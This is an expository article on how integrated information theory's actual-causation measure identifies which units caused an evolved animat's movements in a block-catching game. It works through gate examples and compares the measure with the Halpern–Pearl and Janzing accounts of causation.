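# Finding the causes of an evolved animat's actions and measuring its autonomy

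## Animats, their brains and the question of what caused a movement

An animat is a small simulated agent that senses and moves in a simple artificial world. In research on what causes their movements, animats have brains of at most eight units, each either on or off. These brains evolve over tens of thousands of simulated generations, under selection for success at a task. Because researchers know every unit and every connection, they can calculate which earlier events caused a given movement, and whether those events lay in the animat's sensors or deeper in its brain. The calculation uses mathematics from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness.

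Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, follow one animat through a game in which it has to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. At time step 14 a block is directly above one of the animat's two sensors, so that sensor is on and the other is off. At step 15 one of its two motor units switches on and the animat moves one unit to the right. The active sensor may have caused this movement, but so may units inside the brain, which also feed the motors and whose states depend on what the sensors registered earlier. According to the analysis, the causes were the active sensor and three internal units. At step 32 the same animat makes the same movement, but the causes are different. The other sensor, which connects directly to both motors, is off both times, but its being off helps cause only the second movement.

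### The block-catching world

The game comes from *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014). It takes place on a grid 16 units wide and 36 high (Juel and colleagues give the height as 35). The left and right edges join, so a block that leaves on one side returns on the other. The animat is 3 units wide and sits on the bottom row. In each trial, one block starts at the top and moves one unit down and one unit sideways per time step, always in the same direction. The animat can move one unit left or right per step, or stay where it is. It catches the block if the two overlap at all when the block reaches the bottom. The block's size determines whether catching it counts as a success.

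The two sensors sit at the animat's two ends, with a gap of one unit between them. A sensor is on whenever a block is directly above it, at any height. The animat therefore gets two bits per time step, and they contain nothing about how far away the block is or how far it extends past the sensor. Suppose the animat stands still while a block drifts over it from left to right. With the left sensor written first, the successive readings are these:

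| Block size | Readings, step by step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 00, 01 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 01, 01 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 11, 01, 01 |
| 4 | 10, 10, 11, 11, 01, 01 |

The reading 10 appears in every row, so it isn't enough to identify a block's size. A block drifting the other way produces the same readings in reverse order, so the brain has to combine readings from at least two time steps to determine the direction. Size is sometimes easier to determine. Blocks of size 1 and 2 never produce the reading 11, so if the only blocks are of size 1 and size 3, a single 11 identifies a block of size 3. However, a block of size 3 produces that reading in only one of its five positions over the sensors. The animat's own movement complicates both tasks, since an animat that keeps pace with a block keeps getting the same reading.

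How much memory the game demands thus depends on which blocks fall. Albantakis and colleagues used four versions:

- catch size 1, avoid size 3
- catch size 1, avoid size 2
- catch sizes 1 and 4, avoid sizes 2 and 3
- catch sizes 3 and 6, avoid sizes 4 and 5, which takes a memory of at least three time steps

They also disabled one sensor in the easiest version (sizes 1 and 3), which made it about as demanding as the hardest because the animat then had to rely on memory for both size and direction. Juel and colleagues kept the easiest version, its one-sensor variant, and the version with sizes 1 to 4. In the 2014 experiments, every animat played 128 trials per generation, covering all 16 starting positions and both directions of drift, and its fitness was the share of trials in which it responded correctly.

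### Markov brains

The animat's brain is a Markov brain, a kind of evolvable network that Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017) describe in *Markov Brains*. Its connections are sparse and its components can each compute something different, whereas an ordinary artificial neural network has layers in which every node performs the same type of operation and connects to every node of the next layer. The world sets the states of the sensor units. The states of the two motor units are the action: 10 moves the animat left, 01 moves it right, and 00 and 11 both leave it standing. Up to four hidden units lie between the sensors and motors and can feed one another or themselves. Only their states can hold memory, because the simulation resets the motors to off before each update and overwrites the sensors with fresh input.

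All units update together, and a logic table determines each unit's next state from the present states of its inputs. A unit with the AND function, for instance, switches on only if both its inputs were on. Evolution can produce any such table, including ones with no familiar name. Together, these tables give the transition probability matrix of the whole brain, which lists the probability of going from each present state (row) to each next state (column). The brains in these experiments are deterministic, so every row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Only the sensors and hidden units influence any unit's next state, so with two sensors and four hidden units there are only 2⁶ = 64 combinations to consider. The matrix includes all of them, though many may never come up in play, because a claim about causes involves comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

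A genome encodes the brain's wiring and logic. In the 2014 experiments, it was a string of 1,000 to 20,000 whole numbers between 0 and 255. A gene begins wherever 42 is immediately followed by 213. The next two numbers set how many inputs and outputs a logic gate has, up to four of each. Eight more set which units the gate reads from and writes to, and the numbers after that fill in its logic table.

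Albantakis and colleagues began each run with 100 animats whose brains had no connections. After every generation, the algorithm drew 100 animats with replacement to form the next one, weighting each animat by 1.02 raised to the number of its successful trials, so 35 extra successes roughly doubled its chance of being copied. The copies then mutated. Each number in the genome had a 0.5% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each genome had a 2% chance of losing a stretch of 16 to 512 numbers and a 5% chance of gaining a duplicate of such a stretch. After 60,000 generations of the easiest game, average success across 50 independent runs was about 94%, and 13 runs had produced perfect players. Juel and colleagues stopped at 30,000 generations.

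### General and actual causation

The transition matrix lets anyone predict what an evolved animat will do at every step, but explaining what it does is harder. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) considers the natural explanation, that the animat first establishes a block's size and direction, then follows small blocks and moves away from large ones. This explanation fits some trials, but not every starting condition or every evolved solution. *What Caused What?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) describes the same difficulty in a much larger network, AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. Engineers can record all its parameters and every state it passes through, and still have no straightforward answer to why it chose a particular move.

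Part of the difficulty is that "cause" covers two kinds of claim. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates them with smoking. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim of general (or type) causation, which concerns the effects of a kind of event. "David's smoking for 30 years caused him to get cancer last year" is a claim of actual (or token) causation, which concerns what produced one particular event. For an animat, a general claim might be that activity in a certain sensor makes a move to the right more likely. The corresponding actual claim is that the sensor being on at time step 14 caused the animat to move right at time step 15.

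The transition matrix is enough to check the general claim, by comparing how often the right-hand motor comes on with the sensor on and with it off. Checking the actual claim also requires a rule for dividing credit among all the units, given their states just before the movement. The but-for test used in law, by which A caused B if B would not have happened without A, fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If a motor unit switches on when either of two inputs is on, and both were on, it would still have come on with only one of them on, so by this test neither input caused anything. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many repairs but have not agreed on one. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing framework of causality defines general causation precisely, while a universal mathematical definition of actual causation remains elusive. The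 definition behind the animat results is one of several proposals, and it identifies causes by their causal strength α, measured in bits.

Both kinds of claim also depend on a distinction between observing a state and setting it. Suppose a sensor feeds a hidden unit and a motor, each of which simply copies it, and suppose the sensor is on a quarter of the time. The hidden unit and the motor then always switch on together. Someone who only watched would find that the motor is on whenever the hidden unit is, a conditional probability of 1. If an experimenter reaches in and switches the hidden unit on, however, nothing happens to the motor, which goes on following the sensor and is on a quarter of the time as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to keep the two apart. In his notation,

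$$p(\text{motor on} \mid \text{hidden on}) = 1, \qquad p(\text{motor on} \mid do(\text{hidden on})) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Identifying causes requires the probability of an outcome after an intervention. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) stress in *A macro agent and its actions* that every entry in an animat's transition matrix is a probability of this kind. Each entry gives the probability of the next state after an intervention that puts the network into its present state. Such interventions are difficult and mostly infeasible in a living brain, but a researcher can carry out all of them in a simulated brain of eight units.

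### What integrated information measures

IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, uses the same matrix to calculate a different quantity, integrated information or Φ, which describes the constraints that a system in its current state places on itself. The present state of a few interconnected units rules out some of their possible states one step earlier and one step later. To find Φ, one cuts the system in two by replacing the signals that cross the cut with noise, and measures how much of this constraint disappears. One repeats this for every possible cut, and Φ is the smallest loss. The animat studies use Φ in this sense, which comes from the 2014 version of the theory, IIT 3.0. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version, in which a lower-case φ measures how irreducible the system is, and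 Φ is a sum over the system's internal components and their relations.

Φ is zero if some cut makes no difference, as is always the case in a feed-forward network, where no unit's output returns to it through other units. As Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) explain in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, nothing inside such a network acts on its input layer, and its output layer acts on nothing inside it, however complicated the logic in between. A unit that feeds back only to itself does not raise Φ above zero, because a single unit cannot be cut in two. An animat with zero Φ can still play well. Of the 13 animats that played the easiest block game perfectly, seven had Φ of zero and six had Φ above zero. Φ also does not identify the cause of a particular movement. An animat's motors send nothing back to the rest of its brain, so they fall outside every set of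 units with positive Φ, and asking what caused the step at 15 does not change the value. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues say that IIT describes potential causation, and they built their account of actual causation by applying IIT's principles to a transition that took place. Researchers in this area also use Φ to find where an agent's borders lie.

IIT is contested as a theory of consciousness. *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz, Cheng et al., 2025) argues that its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that an earlier open letter from the same critics "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025). Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic in *Integrated information theory*, but they still conclude that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that no one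 has ever computed it for one. One of their reasons is that the result depends on how one divides matter into units, states and time steps. These are already fixed in an animat's program, so a computer can calculate a definite value of Φ. The causal analysis of movements needs only the transition matrix and a rule for assigning causes, so it can leave open whether that value has anything to do with consciousness.

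## How the actual cause of an event is computed

In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis and colleagues derive their definition of an actual cause from five requirements adapted from IIT: realization, composition, information, integration and exclusion. To find a cause, one starts with an outcome, such as a motor unit being on, and considers which states the brain could have been in just before. Knowing the outcome makes some of these states more probable and others less so. An actual cause is a part of the earlier state that did occur and that the outcome makes more probable. The causal strength α measures this increase in bits.

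### From a transition to a cause

The calculation begins with a transition, which consists of the network's states at times $t-1$ and $t$. Realization requires that this transition be possible, meaning that its probability in the transition matrix is above zero, and that only states that occurred in it count as causes or effects. For example, a sensor that was off at $t-1$ can be a cause only in its off state.

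Composition requires considering sets of units as well as single units. An occurrence is any set of units in the states they had at one time step, and every earlier occurrence is a candidate cause of every later one. An animat with two sensors and four hidden units has $2^6-1=63$ candidate causes at each step. Its two motors form three later occurrences, one for each motor and one for the pair, and each may have its own cause.

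For a candidate $x$ and a later occurrence $y$, one then needs the probability of $x$ given $y$. It comes from the cause repertoire of $y$, a probability distribution over the states that the candidate's units could have been in. When $y$ is a single unit,

$$\pi(x\mid y)=\frac{\sum_{w}p\big(y\mid do(x,w)\big)}{\sum_{z}p\big(y\mid do(z)\big)},$$

where $w$ runs over all states of the earlier units outside the candidate, and $z$ over all states of all the earlier units. In a deterministic network this is a matter of counting. One lists the earlier states that would have led to $y$, and $\pi(x\mid y)$ is the share of them in which the candidate's units have the states they really had. Every state has the same weight in the count, however often the network visits it. When $y$ consists of several units, one multiplies their separate repertoires and rescales the product so that it sums to 1.

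Information is the requirement that $y$ raise the probability of $x$. Without any knowledge of $y$, all $2^m$ states of a candidate with $m$ binary units are equally probable, so $\pi(x)=1/2^m$. The cause information is the logarithm of the ratio,

$$\rho(x,y)=\log_2\frac{\pi(x\mid y)}{\pi(x)},$$

and a candidate for which it is zero or negative is not a cause of $y$.

Integration matters when $y$ has several units. Taken as a whole, $y$ must specify $x$ better than its parts do separately. To check this, one divides $y$ into parts, assigns each part some of the candidate's units (no unit to more than one part), and multiplies the probabilities that the parts give for their own units. Any candidate unit without a part counts as unconstrained. One tries every such partition and keeps the one that removes the least information, the minimum information partition or MIP. The causal strength is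 the amount it removes:

$$\alpha(x,y)=\log_2\frac{\pi(x\mid y)}{\pi(x\mid y)_{\text{MIP}}}.$$

A single unit has no parts to separate, so its only partition cuts it off from the candidate completely. The denominator is then $\pi(x)$, so α equals ρ.

Exclusion requires that an occurrence have at most one actual cause, the candidate with the highest α. Adding an irrelevant unit to a candidate leaves α unchanged, so a minimality rule discards any candidate that contains a smaller one with the same maximal α. If several candidates are still tied, it is undetermined which of them is the cause. If no candidate has a positive α, the occurrence has no cause within the network. The units that make up the actual cause are its purview.

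### Gates with two inputs

The table shows this procedure applied to four gates with inputs A and B. In each case, both inputs are on at $t-1$ and the gate is on at $t$.

| Gate | Inputs (AB) that turn it on | α for A on | α for B on | α for both on | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 11, 10, 01 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | A or B, undetermined |
| AND | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A and B together |
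| XNOR (on if the inputs agree) | 11, 00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A and B together |
| On unless A is on and B is off | 11, 01, 00 | below zero | 0.415 | 0.415 | B |

Three input states turn the OR gate on, and A is on in two of them. The strength of A as a cause is therefore

$$\log_2\frac{2/3}{1/2}=0.415\text{ bits},$$

and the same goes for B. For the pair, the probability is one in three against an unconstrained one in four, which is again a ratio of 4/3. The minimality rule discards the pair, and A and B remain tied. One of them is the actual cause, but nothing in the network settles which. Had B been off, there would have been no tie. B is off in only one of the three states on the list, so the gate's being on makes that less probable than before, and A would have been the sole cause.

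The AND gate turns on only when both inputs are on. If the gate is on, input A must have been on. The unconstrained probability of A being on is 1/2, so this gives $\log_2(1/\tfrac12)=1$ bit. Both inputs must also have been on together, which has an unconstrained probability of 1/4 and gives $\log_2(1/\tfrac14)=2$ bits. The pair is the cause because it has the higher value.

When an XNOR gate is on, its output carries no information about either input alone, because A is on in exactly half of the states that turn the gate on. The output does carry information about the pair, because it raises the probability of the pair's actual state from 1/4 to 1/2. The entry *actual causation* on an IIT wiki describes the opposite case, an XOR gate that is on because one input was on and the other off. The cause there is also the pair rather than either input alone.

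A story from philosophy illustrates the fourth gate. An assassin poisons the king's tea (A), a bodyguard adds an antidote (B), and the king survives. He would have died only if he had taken the poison without the antidote. The poisoning makes his survival less probable, so only the antidote is a cause of it. If neither the assassin nor the bodyguard had acted, the cause of his survival would have been the absence of poison.

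A recording of the units' states would look the same for all four gates. The causes of their outputs differ because the gates would have responded differently to other inputs.

### Causes as sufficient sets

The gate results have a pattern that follows from Bayes' rule. Because all earlier states have equal weight, one can turn the ratio around:

$$\frac{\pi(x\mid y)}{\pi(x)}=\frac{p(y\mid do(x))}{p(y)},$$

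where both probabilities on the right are averages over whatever inputs remain free. When $y$ is a single unit, this ratio is largest if fixing $x$ guarantees $y$. In a deterministic network some candidate always achieves this, since the complete earlier state does. The actual cause of a single unit's state is thus a set of inputs that was enough to guarantee it and that contains no superfluous member. Albantakis and colleagues didn't put sufficiency into the definition, but in these cases it comes out of the calculation.

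The strength α of such a cause is $-\log_2 p(y)$, which depends only on the share of possible inputs that would have produced the same outcome. Three quarters of the inputs turn an OR gate on, so the cause of its being on has a strength of 0.415 bits. One quarter turn an AND gate on, which gives 2 bits, while the cause of an AND gate being off has a strength of only 0.415 bits. A high α therefore means that the outcome was rare for that mechanism, regardless of how many units are in the cause.

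"Rare" here means rare when all states are weighted equally, not rare in the network's usual behavior. Albantakis and colleagues defend equal weights on the ground that the same mechanism going through the same transition should always have the same causes. How often A or B is on makes no difference to what either did to the gate on a particular occasion. Weights taken from observed frequencies would change α. They would not change which sets are sufficient if every state had some weight, but states that the network never reaches would have none. Suppose that both inputs of an AND gate, A and B, copy the same sensor, so that they always agree. In the observed data, the gate comes on whenever A is on, because B is always on as well. Either input alone would then count as a sufficient cause, as with an OR gate. Setting the inputs independently shows that the AND gate needs both. This requires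 knowing how the network would behave in states that never occur, which is known for an animat.

In a noisy network, a cause need not be sufficient for its effect. Albantakis and colleagues consider a unit that copies its input with occasional errors. When both are on, the input is the cause of the unit's state, with a strength of 0.848 bits, which corresponds to copying correctly nine times in ten. With perfect copying, the strength would be 1 bit. When the input is on but the unit stays off, the unit's state has no cause in the network. They suggest that the cause then lies in a variable missing from the model or in real physical noise.

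### Threshold units

A linear threshold unit switches on when at least $k$ of its $n$ inputs are on. OR gates ($k=1$), AND gates ($k=n$) and the simplest models of a neuron are all linear threshold units. Albantakis and colleagues prove that when such a unit is on, its actual cause is a set of exactly $k$ active inputs. The proof compares candidate causes of different sizes. Adding an active input to a candidate makes the outcome more probable, until the candidate contains $k$ of them and the outcome is certain. Further active inputs don't change the probability, so they are excluded by the minimality requirement, and including an inactive input never increases α.

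A majority gate with four inputs has $k=3$. Suppose that A, B and C are on, D is off, and the gate is on. Of the 16 possible input states, five turn the gate on (one with all four inputs on and four with exactly three on), so its unconstrained probability of being on is 5/16.

| Candidate | Probability that the gate comes on, given the candidate | α (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| D off | 1/8 | below zero |
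| A on | 1/2 | 0.678 |
| A and B on | 3/4 | 1.263 |
| A, B and C on | 1 | 1.678 |
| A, B and C on, D off | 1 | 1.678 |

By symmetry, B alone and C alone each have the same value as A alone, and the other two pairs of active inputs have the same value as A and B. The cause is A, B and C together, because the last candidate in the table contains them and is no stronger. If D had also been on, four sets of three inputs would have tied, and it would have been undetermined which of them was the cause.

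For a unit that is off, the same rule applies with on and off swapped, so the cause is a set of $n-k+1$ inactive inputs. (The paper gives this number as $n-k$, which can't be right because an AND gate that is off would then have no cause.) For example, when a majority gate with four inputs is off, the cause is that two particular inputs were off.

Ties can also involve sets of different sizes. In a puzzle from the literature that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, five voters A to E determine an outcome F. If A and B vote alike, F copies them. If they differ, F copies A when B, C, D and E all agree, and otherwise follows the majority. A and B vote 1, the others vote 0, and F is 1. The votes of A and B were enough to produce this outcome, and so were the votes of A, C, D and E. If B had voted 0, it would have agreed with C, D and E, and F would still have copied A's 1. Both sets have an α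 of 1 bit, and neither contains the other. The minimality rule removes a candidate only if it contains a smaller one, so the cause remains undetermined between the set of A and B, which many people would name as the cause, and the set of four.

### When several units share a cause

So far $y$ has been a single unit, so the partition has had no effect. It matters when $y$ includes several units, such as the joint state of two motors. The simplest example is an OR gate and an AND gate that share the inputs A and B. At $t-1$, A is on and B is off, so at $t$ the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off.

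Taken singly, the gates have different causes. The OR gate is on because A was on, and the AND gate is off because B was off, each with a strength of 0.415 bits. To find out whether the joint state has a cause of its own, one combines the two cause repertoires over the pair of inputs:

| Input state (AB) | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given OR on | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Given AND off | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
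| Given both (product, rescaled) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The state that really occurred, 10, has a probability of 1/2. Now partition the pair of gates, so that the OR gate specifies only A and the AND gate only B. The OR gate gives A's being on a probability of 2/3, and the AND gate gives B's being off a probability of 2/3, which makes 4/9 for the two together. Every other partition leaves a lower probability, so this is the least damaging one, and

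$$\alpha=\log_2\frac{1/2}{4/9}=\log_2\frac{9}{8}=0.17\text{ bits}.$$

Neither input by itself is a candidate cause of the two gates' joint state. The OR gate being on makes it more probable that A was on, the AND gate being off makes it less probable, and the two effects cancel exactly. The actual cause of the joint state is therefore the pair of inputs, and each gate also has its own separate cause.

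These 0.17 bits arise because the two gates share their inputs. If each gate had its own two inputs, one on and one off, the causes of the single gates would stay the same. But the probability of the joint cause would be 4/9 both before and after the partition, so α would be zero and the joint state would have no cause beyond those of its parts.

In other networks, the joint cause includes a fact that is absent from the separate causes. Take two XNOR gates, one comparing A with B and the other comparing B with C, with all three inputs on. The first gate is on because A and B were in the same state, and the second because B and C were. The cause of the joint state is the set of all three inputs, which can be read as the fact that all three were in the same state. In the combined repertoire, the state 111 has a probability of 1/2, since only 000 is also consistent with both gates being on.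 The best partition reduces this to 1/4, so the strength of the cause is 1 bit.

### Actual effects

The same procedure also runs forwards to find the actual effect of an earlier occurrence $x$. One compares the probability of each later occurrence with and without $x$ fixed, subtracts what remains under the least damaging partition, and keeps the strongest and smallest candidate. In this direction, the partition divides $x$, and exclusion limits each earlier occurrence to one effect. Any number of earlier occurrences can share an effect, so an occurrence can have an actual effect without being its actual cause.

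When both inputs to the OR gate are on, the actual effect of each input is that the gate is on, but at most one of them is the cause. The majority gate has a single cause, the set of A, B and C, but seven occurrences have an effect on it: each of the three active inputs, each pair, and all three together. The effect is 0.678 bits for a single input, 0.585 for a pair and 0.415 for all three. It weakens as the set grows because the least damaging partition removes only one input, so α measures only what that input added to the others.

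Albantakis and colleagues use the distinction to resolve a disputed case, a unit D that computes (A and B) or C. In the accompanying story, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, C loads and shoots his own gun, and a prisoner dies. The dispute is over whether A's loading the gun caused the death. The prisoner dies in five of the eight input states. Fixing A as on, with B and C free, raises the probability of death from 5/8 to 3/4, so A's action has an actual effect of $\log_2(6/5)=0.263$ bits. Fixing C as on makes death certain, so C's action has an actual effect of 0.678 bits. C's action is the only actual cause of the death, because it was sufficient for the death and A's was not.

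A has an effect even though B never fired because the calculation lets B's state vary. Treating B's off state as a background condition, fixed for the whole analysis, removes A's effect. Fixing a unit can also change causal strengths. If D's vote in the majority gate is fixed at off from the start, the gate comes on only when A, B and C are all on. The cause is the same, but its strength rises from 1.678 to 3 bits. Whoever applies the method therefore has to decide which units can vary, and a value of α is hard to interpret without knowing that decision.

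Causes and effects can also involve different units. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a small classifier with three inputs in a row and three detectors. One detects a dot (exactly one input on), one a segment (two neighbouring inputs on, the third off), and one a line (all three on). When the input is 001, only the dot detector comes on. The actual cause of the segment detector being off is that the middle input is off. But the actual effect of the middle input being off is the state of all three detectors, because it rules out a segment and a line and makes a dot more probable. The input that is on has no actual effect alone, because when the other two inputs can each be on or off, it makes it less probable that exactly one input is on.

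Albantakis and colleagues call the full set of a transition's causes and effects its causal account. The account for the OR and AND gates with shared inputs has five links. Two link each gate to its cause, two link each input to its effect, and one links the joint state of the gates to its cause. The inputs have no joint effect because A being on already guarantees that the OR gate comes on, and B being off guarantees that the AND gate stays off, so considering the inputs together adds nothing.

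One can also partition the whole account and measure how much total causal strength is lost. For these gates, the loss is the 0.17 bits of the joint cause. For the king and his bodyguard, it is zero, because one can remove the assassin without changing any link. Albantakis and colleagues suggest using this quantity to find clusters in larger networks. In one of their examples, a whole transition has a value of 0.03 bits, while its upper and lower halves, each with four variables, have 0.83 bits.

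### Software, and the definition since IIT 4.0

PyPhi, a free software toolbox for IIT, can run these calculations. Its guide *Actual Causation* works through a version of the OR and AND example in which the two gates' inputs are their own previous states. The user supplies the network, its states before and after, and the units to consider at each time. The program returns the same five links, four with a strength of 0.415 bits and one, the joint cause, with a strength of 0.1699 bits. According to the reference page for PyPhi's *actual* module, the program holds all other units in their actual states unless the user chooses to average over them, and it counts a negative α as zero.

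Examining only the OR gate freezes the AND gate in its off state in the background, so the OR gate copies its own previous state. The OR gate's strength as a cause and its strength as an effect then both rise from 0.415 to 1 bit.

The computed cause also depends on PyPhi's settings. According to its documentation, the two-way partitions of IIT 3.0 give incorrect results for actual causation. The correct setting considers all partitions, though the guide's own example uses an approximation that it describes as reasonable. An older edition of PyPhi's *Actual Causation* also told users to choose the smaller purview in a tie. This removes superfluous units, as the minimality rule does, but in the five-voter puzzle it would select A and B, whereas the definition leaves the cause undetermined.

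IIT has changed since the 2019 account of actual causation. Version 4.0, which Albantakis and colleagues published in a journal in 2023, introduced an explicit assessment of causal relations and a new measure of intrinsic information, which they describe as the only one consistent with the theory's postulates. The definition of actual causation has not been updated to match. PyPhi's module for actual causation still cites the 2019 paper, and its worked example begins by loading the settings for IIT 3.0. The wiki entry and the *Actual Causation* page of the University of Wisconsin's Center for Sleep and Consciousness also still refer to the 2019 account. The center's page adds a demonstration on a small neural network trained to classify irises, in which visitors can select neurons and see the strength of the link between them.

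The α values in the animat studies therefore use the 2019 log ratio, not the measure that now defines Φ. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledged at the time that other measures of cause information were possible, and PyPhi users can substitute one. A different measure could change the value of α in bits and also which candidate has the highest α, and so which units count as the cause.

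## How this definition differs from other accounts of causation

Other definitions of actual causation can name different causes for the same movement. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition as the most influential, judging by citations. Their definition keeps the but-for test but allows it to be applied under altered circumstances. In *Causes and Explanations* (2001), Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match is enough to burn it down. Without the first match, the forest would still burn. But if the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the fire would have depended on the first. Halpern and Pearl consider dependence under such a hypothetical circumstance, or contingency, enough to make the first match a cause.

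### Three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition

A model consists of variables and equations that determine their values. A set of variables $X$ having the values $x$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if $X=x$ and $\varphi$ both happened, $\varphi$ depends on $X$ under a permitted contingency, and no smaller part of $X$ meets these first two conditions. Only the rule for which contingencies are permitted has changed over the years.

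In the original version, one divides the variables into a set $Z$, which includes $X$, and a remainder $W$. There must be alternative values $x'$ and $w$ such that

$$[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad [X\leftarrow x,\,W\leftarrow w,\,Z'\leftarrow z]\,\varphi \;\text{ for every } Z'\subseteq Z,$$

where the brackets list what one sets by intervention, and $z$ stands for the values that the variables in $Z'$ really had. In words, changing $X$ under the contingency prevents the outcome. Restoring $X$ brings the outcome back, even if one also returns other variables in $Z$ to their actual values.

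The updated version of 2005 adds that the outcome must also return when only some of the variables in $W$ take their new values. The reason for the addition was a case in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. The original version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in a contingency where B shoots and C doesn't. For the loading to be a cause under the updated version, the prisoner must also die when C doesn't shoot and B, as in the actual case, doesn't either. The prisoner survives in that case, so A's loading is not a cause.

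Halpern's modified version, proposed in 2015, lets variables in $W$ be held only at their actual values, which makes the second formula automatically true. For a gate and its direct inputs, a cause is a minimal set of inputs that, if different, could have changed the output while all other inputs stayed the same. Halpern proves that the three versions agree on ordinary but-for causes. All three remain in use, and *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates them for the diagrams engineers use to trace system failures.

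### Averaging over the other inputs or holding them fixed

The IIT account averages over all states of the units outside the candidate cause and uses no contingencies. For example, an XOR gate is on when its inputs differ. Suppose input A is on and input B is off. If B stays off, the gate is on only when A is on, so A is a but-for cause, and B is one by the same reasoning. But if we average over B's states, the gate is on half the time whether A is on or off, so only the pair is a cause, as with the XNOR gate.

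Albantakis and colleagues argue that fixing an input largely ignores the mechanism, because a mechanism is fully described only by its responses to all possible inputs. For example, an XOR gate and an OR gate behave identically when input B is held off. Averaging over the input's possible states also avoids having to decide which contingencies to permit. The Halpern–Pearl definition has needed repeated revision on this point.

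Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences* that averaging can hide a real influence. Changing one input of an XOR gate changes the output whatever the other input's fixed value, yet the average effect is zero. They therefore reject average causal effect as a measure of a connection's strength, because removing a connection of zero strength should have no consequence. This objection applies less to the IIT account because it also tests both inputs together. Still, someone who could see that input B was off and could change only input A would have had complete control of the gate, and the account doesn't credit A with that.

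If a motor unit computed XOR from a sensor and a hidden unit, both methods would include these two units in the explanation of a movement, and would differ only on whether the units counted as two causes or one.

### One cause or several

In Halpern's forest-fire example, lightning strikes and someone drops a match. If the fire needs both, they are two separate causes under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, while under the IIT account the cause is the pair. If either is enough, the Halpern–Pearl versions give different answers. The table also includes some majority votes among 11 people, which Albantakis and colleagues discuss.

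| Case | Original and updated versions | Modified version | IIT account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, both inputs on | each input | each input | the pair |
| OR, both inputs on | each input | the pair | one input, undetermined which |
| Vote of 6 to 5 | each of the 6 | each of the 6 | the set of 6 |
| Vote of 8 to 3 | each of the 8 | every set of 3 | a set of 6, undetermined which |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | each of the 11 | every set of 6 | a set of 6, undetermined which |

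Albantakis and colleagues object that the modified version reverses the logic of the gates, because it gives OR a joint cause and AND separate causes. They also find it odd that the size of a cause varies with the margin of victory, even though winning always takes six votes. Both objections depend on the idea that a cause should be what was enough for the outcome. In the modified version, a cause is what would have had to be different to change the outcome, and changing three votes would have reversed a result of 8 to 3. Both accounts describe the mechanism correctly, and the examples can't show that one of them is the real meaning of "cause".

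Leaving the cause undetermined is harder to defend. Albantakis and colleagues accept this because they think that naming several causes multiplies causal power beyond necessity. In the unanimous vote, for example, the modified version makes each voter part of 252 different causes. In their account, the lightning and the match do each have an actual effect, and *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a later statement of the theory, keeps this separation of causes from effects. Graded accounts can instead divide responsibility among the causes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds to every possible group of the others, so two interchangeable arsonists would get equal shares.

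For a single motor unit in a deterministic brain, the IIT account and the modified version often identify the same units. Suppose that only one minimal set of inputs guaranteed the motor's state, so that this set is the unique cause under the IIT account. Changing any member of the set would have changed the motor's state, because otherwise the remaining inputs would have been enough without that member, and there would have been a second such set. Changing only inputs outside the set would have had no effect. The modified version therefore identifies the same units, but as separate causes.

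The accounts can differ when two possible causes tie. Suppose a sensor and a hidden unit are both on and both feed a motor that computes OR. Under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, both are involved in causing the motor's output. The IIT account leaves open whether the cause was the sensor or the hidden unit, so any score of how far the movement came from within the animat depends on how the researcher handles the tie.

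### Equal weights for all past states

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of a connection by cutting it. They feed the loose end with random values, drawn with the frequencies at which the source unit really takes them, and calculate how far the behavior of the whole network departs from what it was:

$$C = D(P\,\|\,P_{\text{cut}}).$$

Here $P$ and $P_{\text{cut}}$ are the joint distributions of all variables before and after the cut, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose an OR gate has two independent inputs, A and B, where A is on 90% of the time and B is on 10% of the time. The connection from A then has a strength of 0.42 bits and the connection from B only 0.05 bits, because A is usually on, and B makes no difference when A is on. Under the IIT account, each connection has a strength of 0.415 bits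 when both inputs are on, regardless of these frequencies.

Janzing and colleagues prefer to weight inputs by their observed frequencies because they want to measure factual influence. A measure of potential influence would also count inputs that rarely or never occur. Albantakis and colleagues agree that these weights make sense for measuring a connection's expected strength, but not for finding the causes of a single event. Both approaches require knowing how the system would behave in states it never visits. For example, if the two inputs of an XOR gate always agree, the gate is always off. Cutting one connection reveals its strength only because the gate then receives input combinations that never occurred before.

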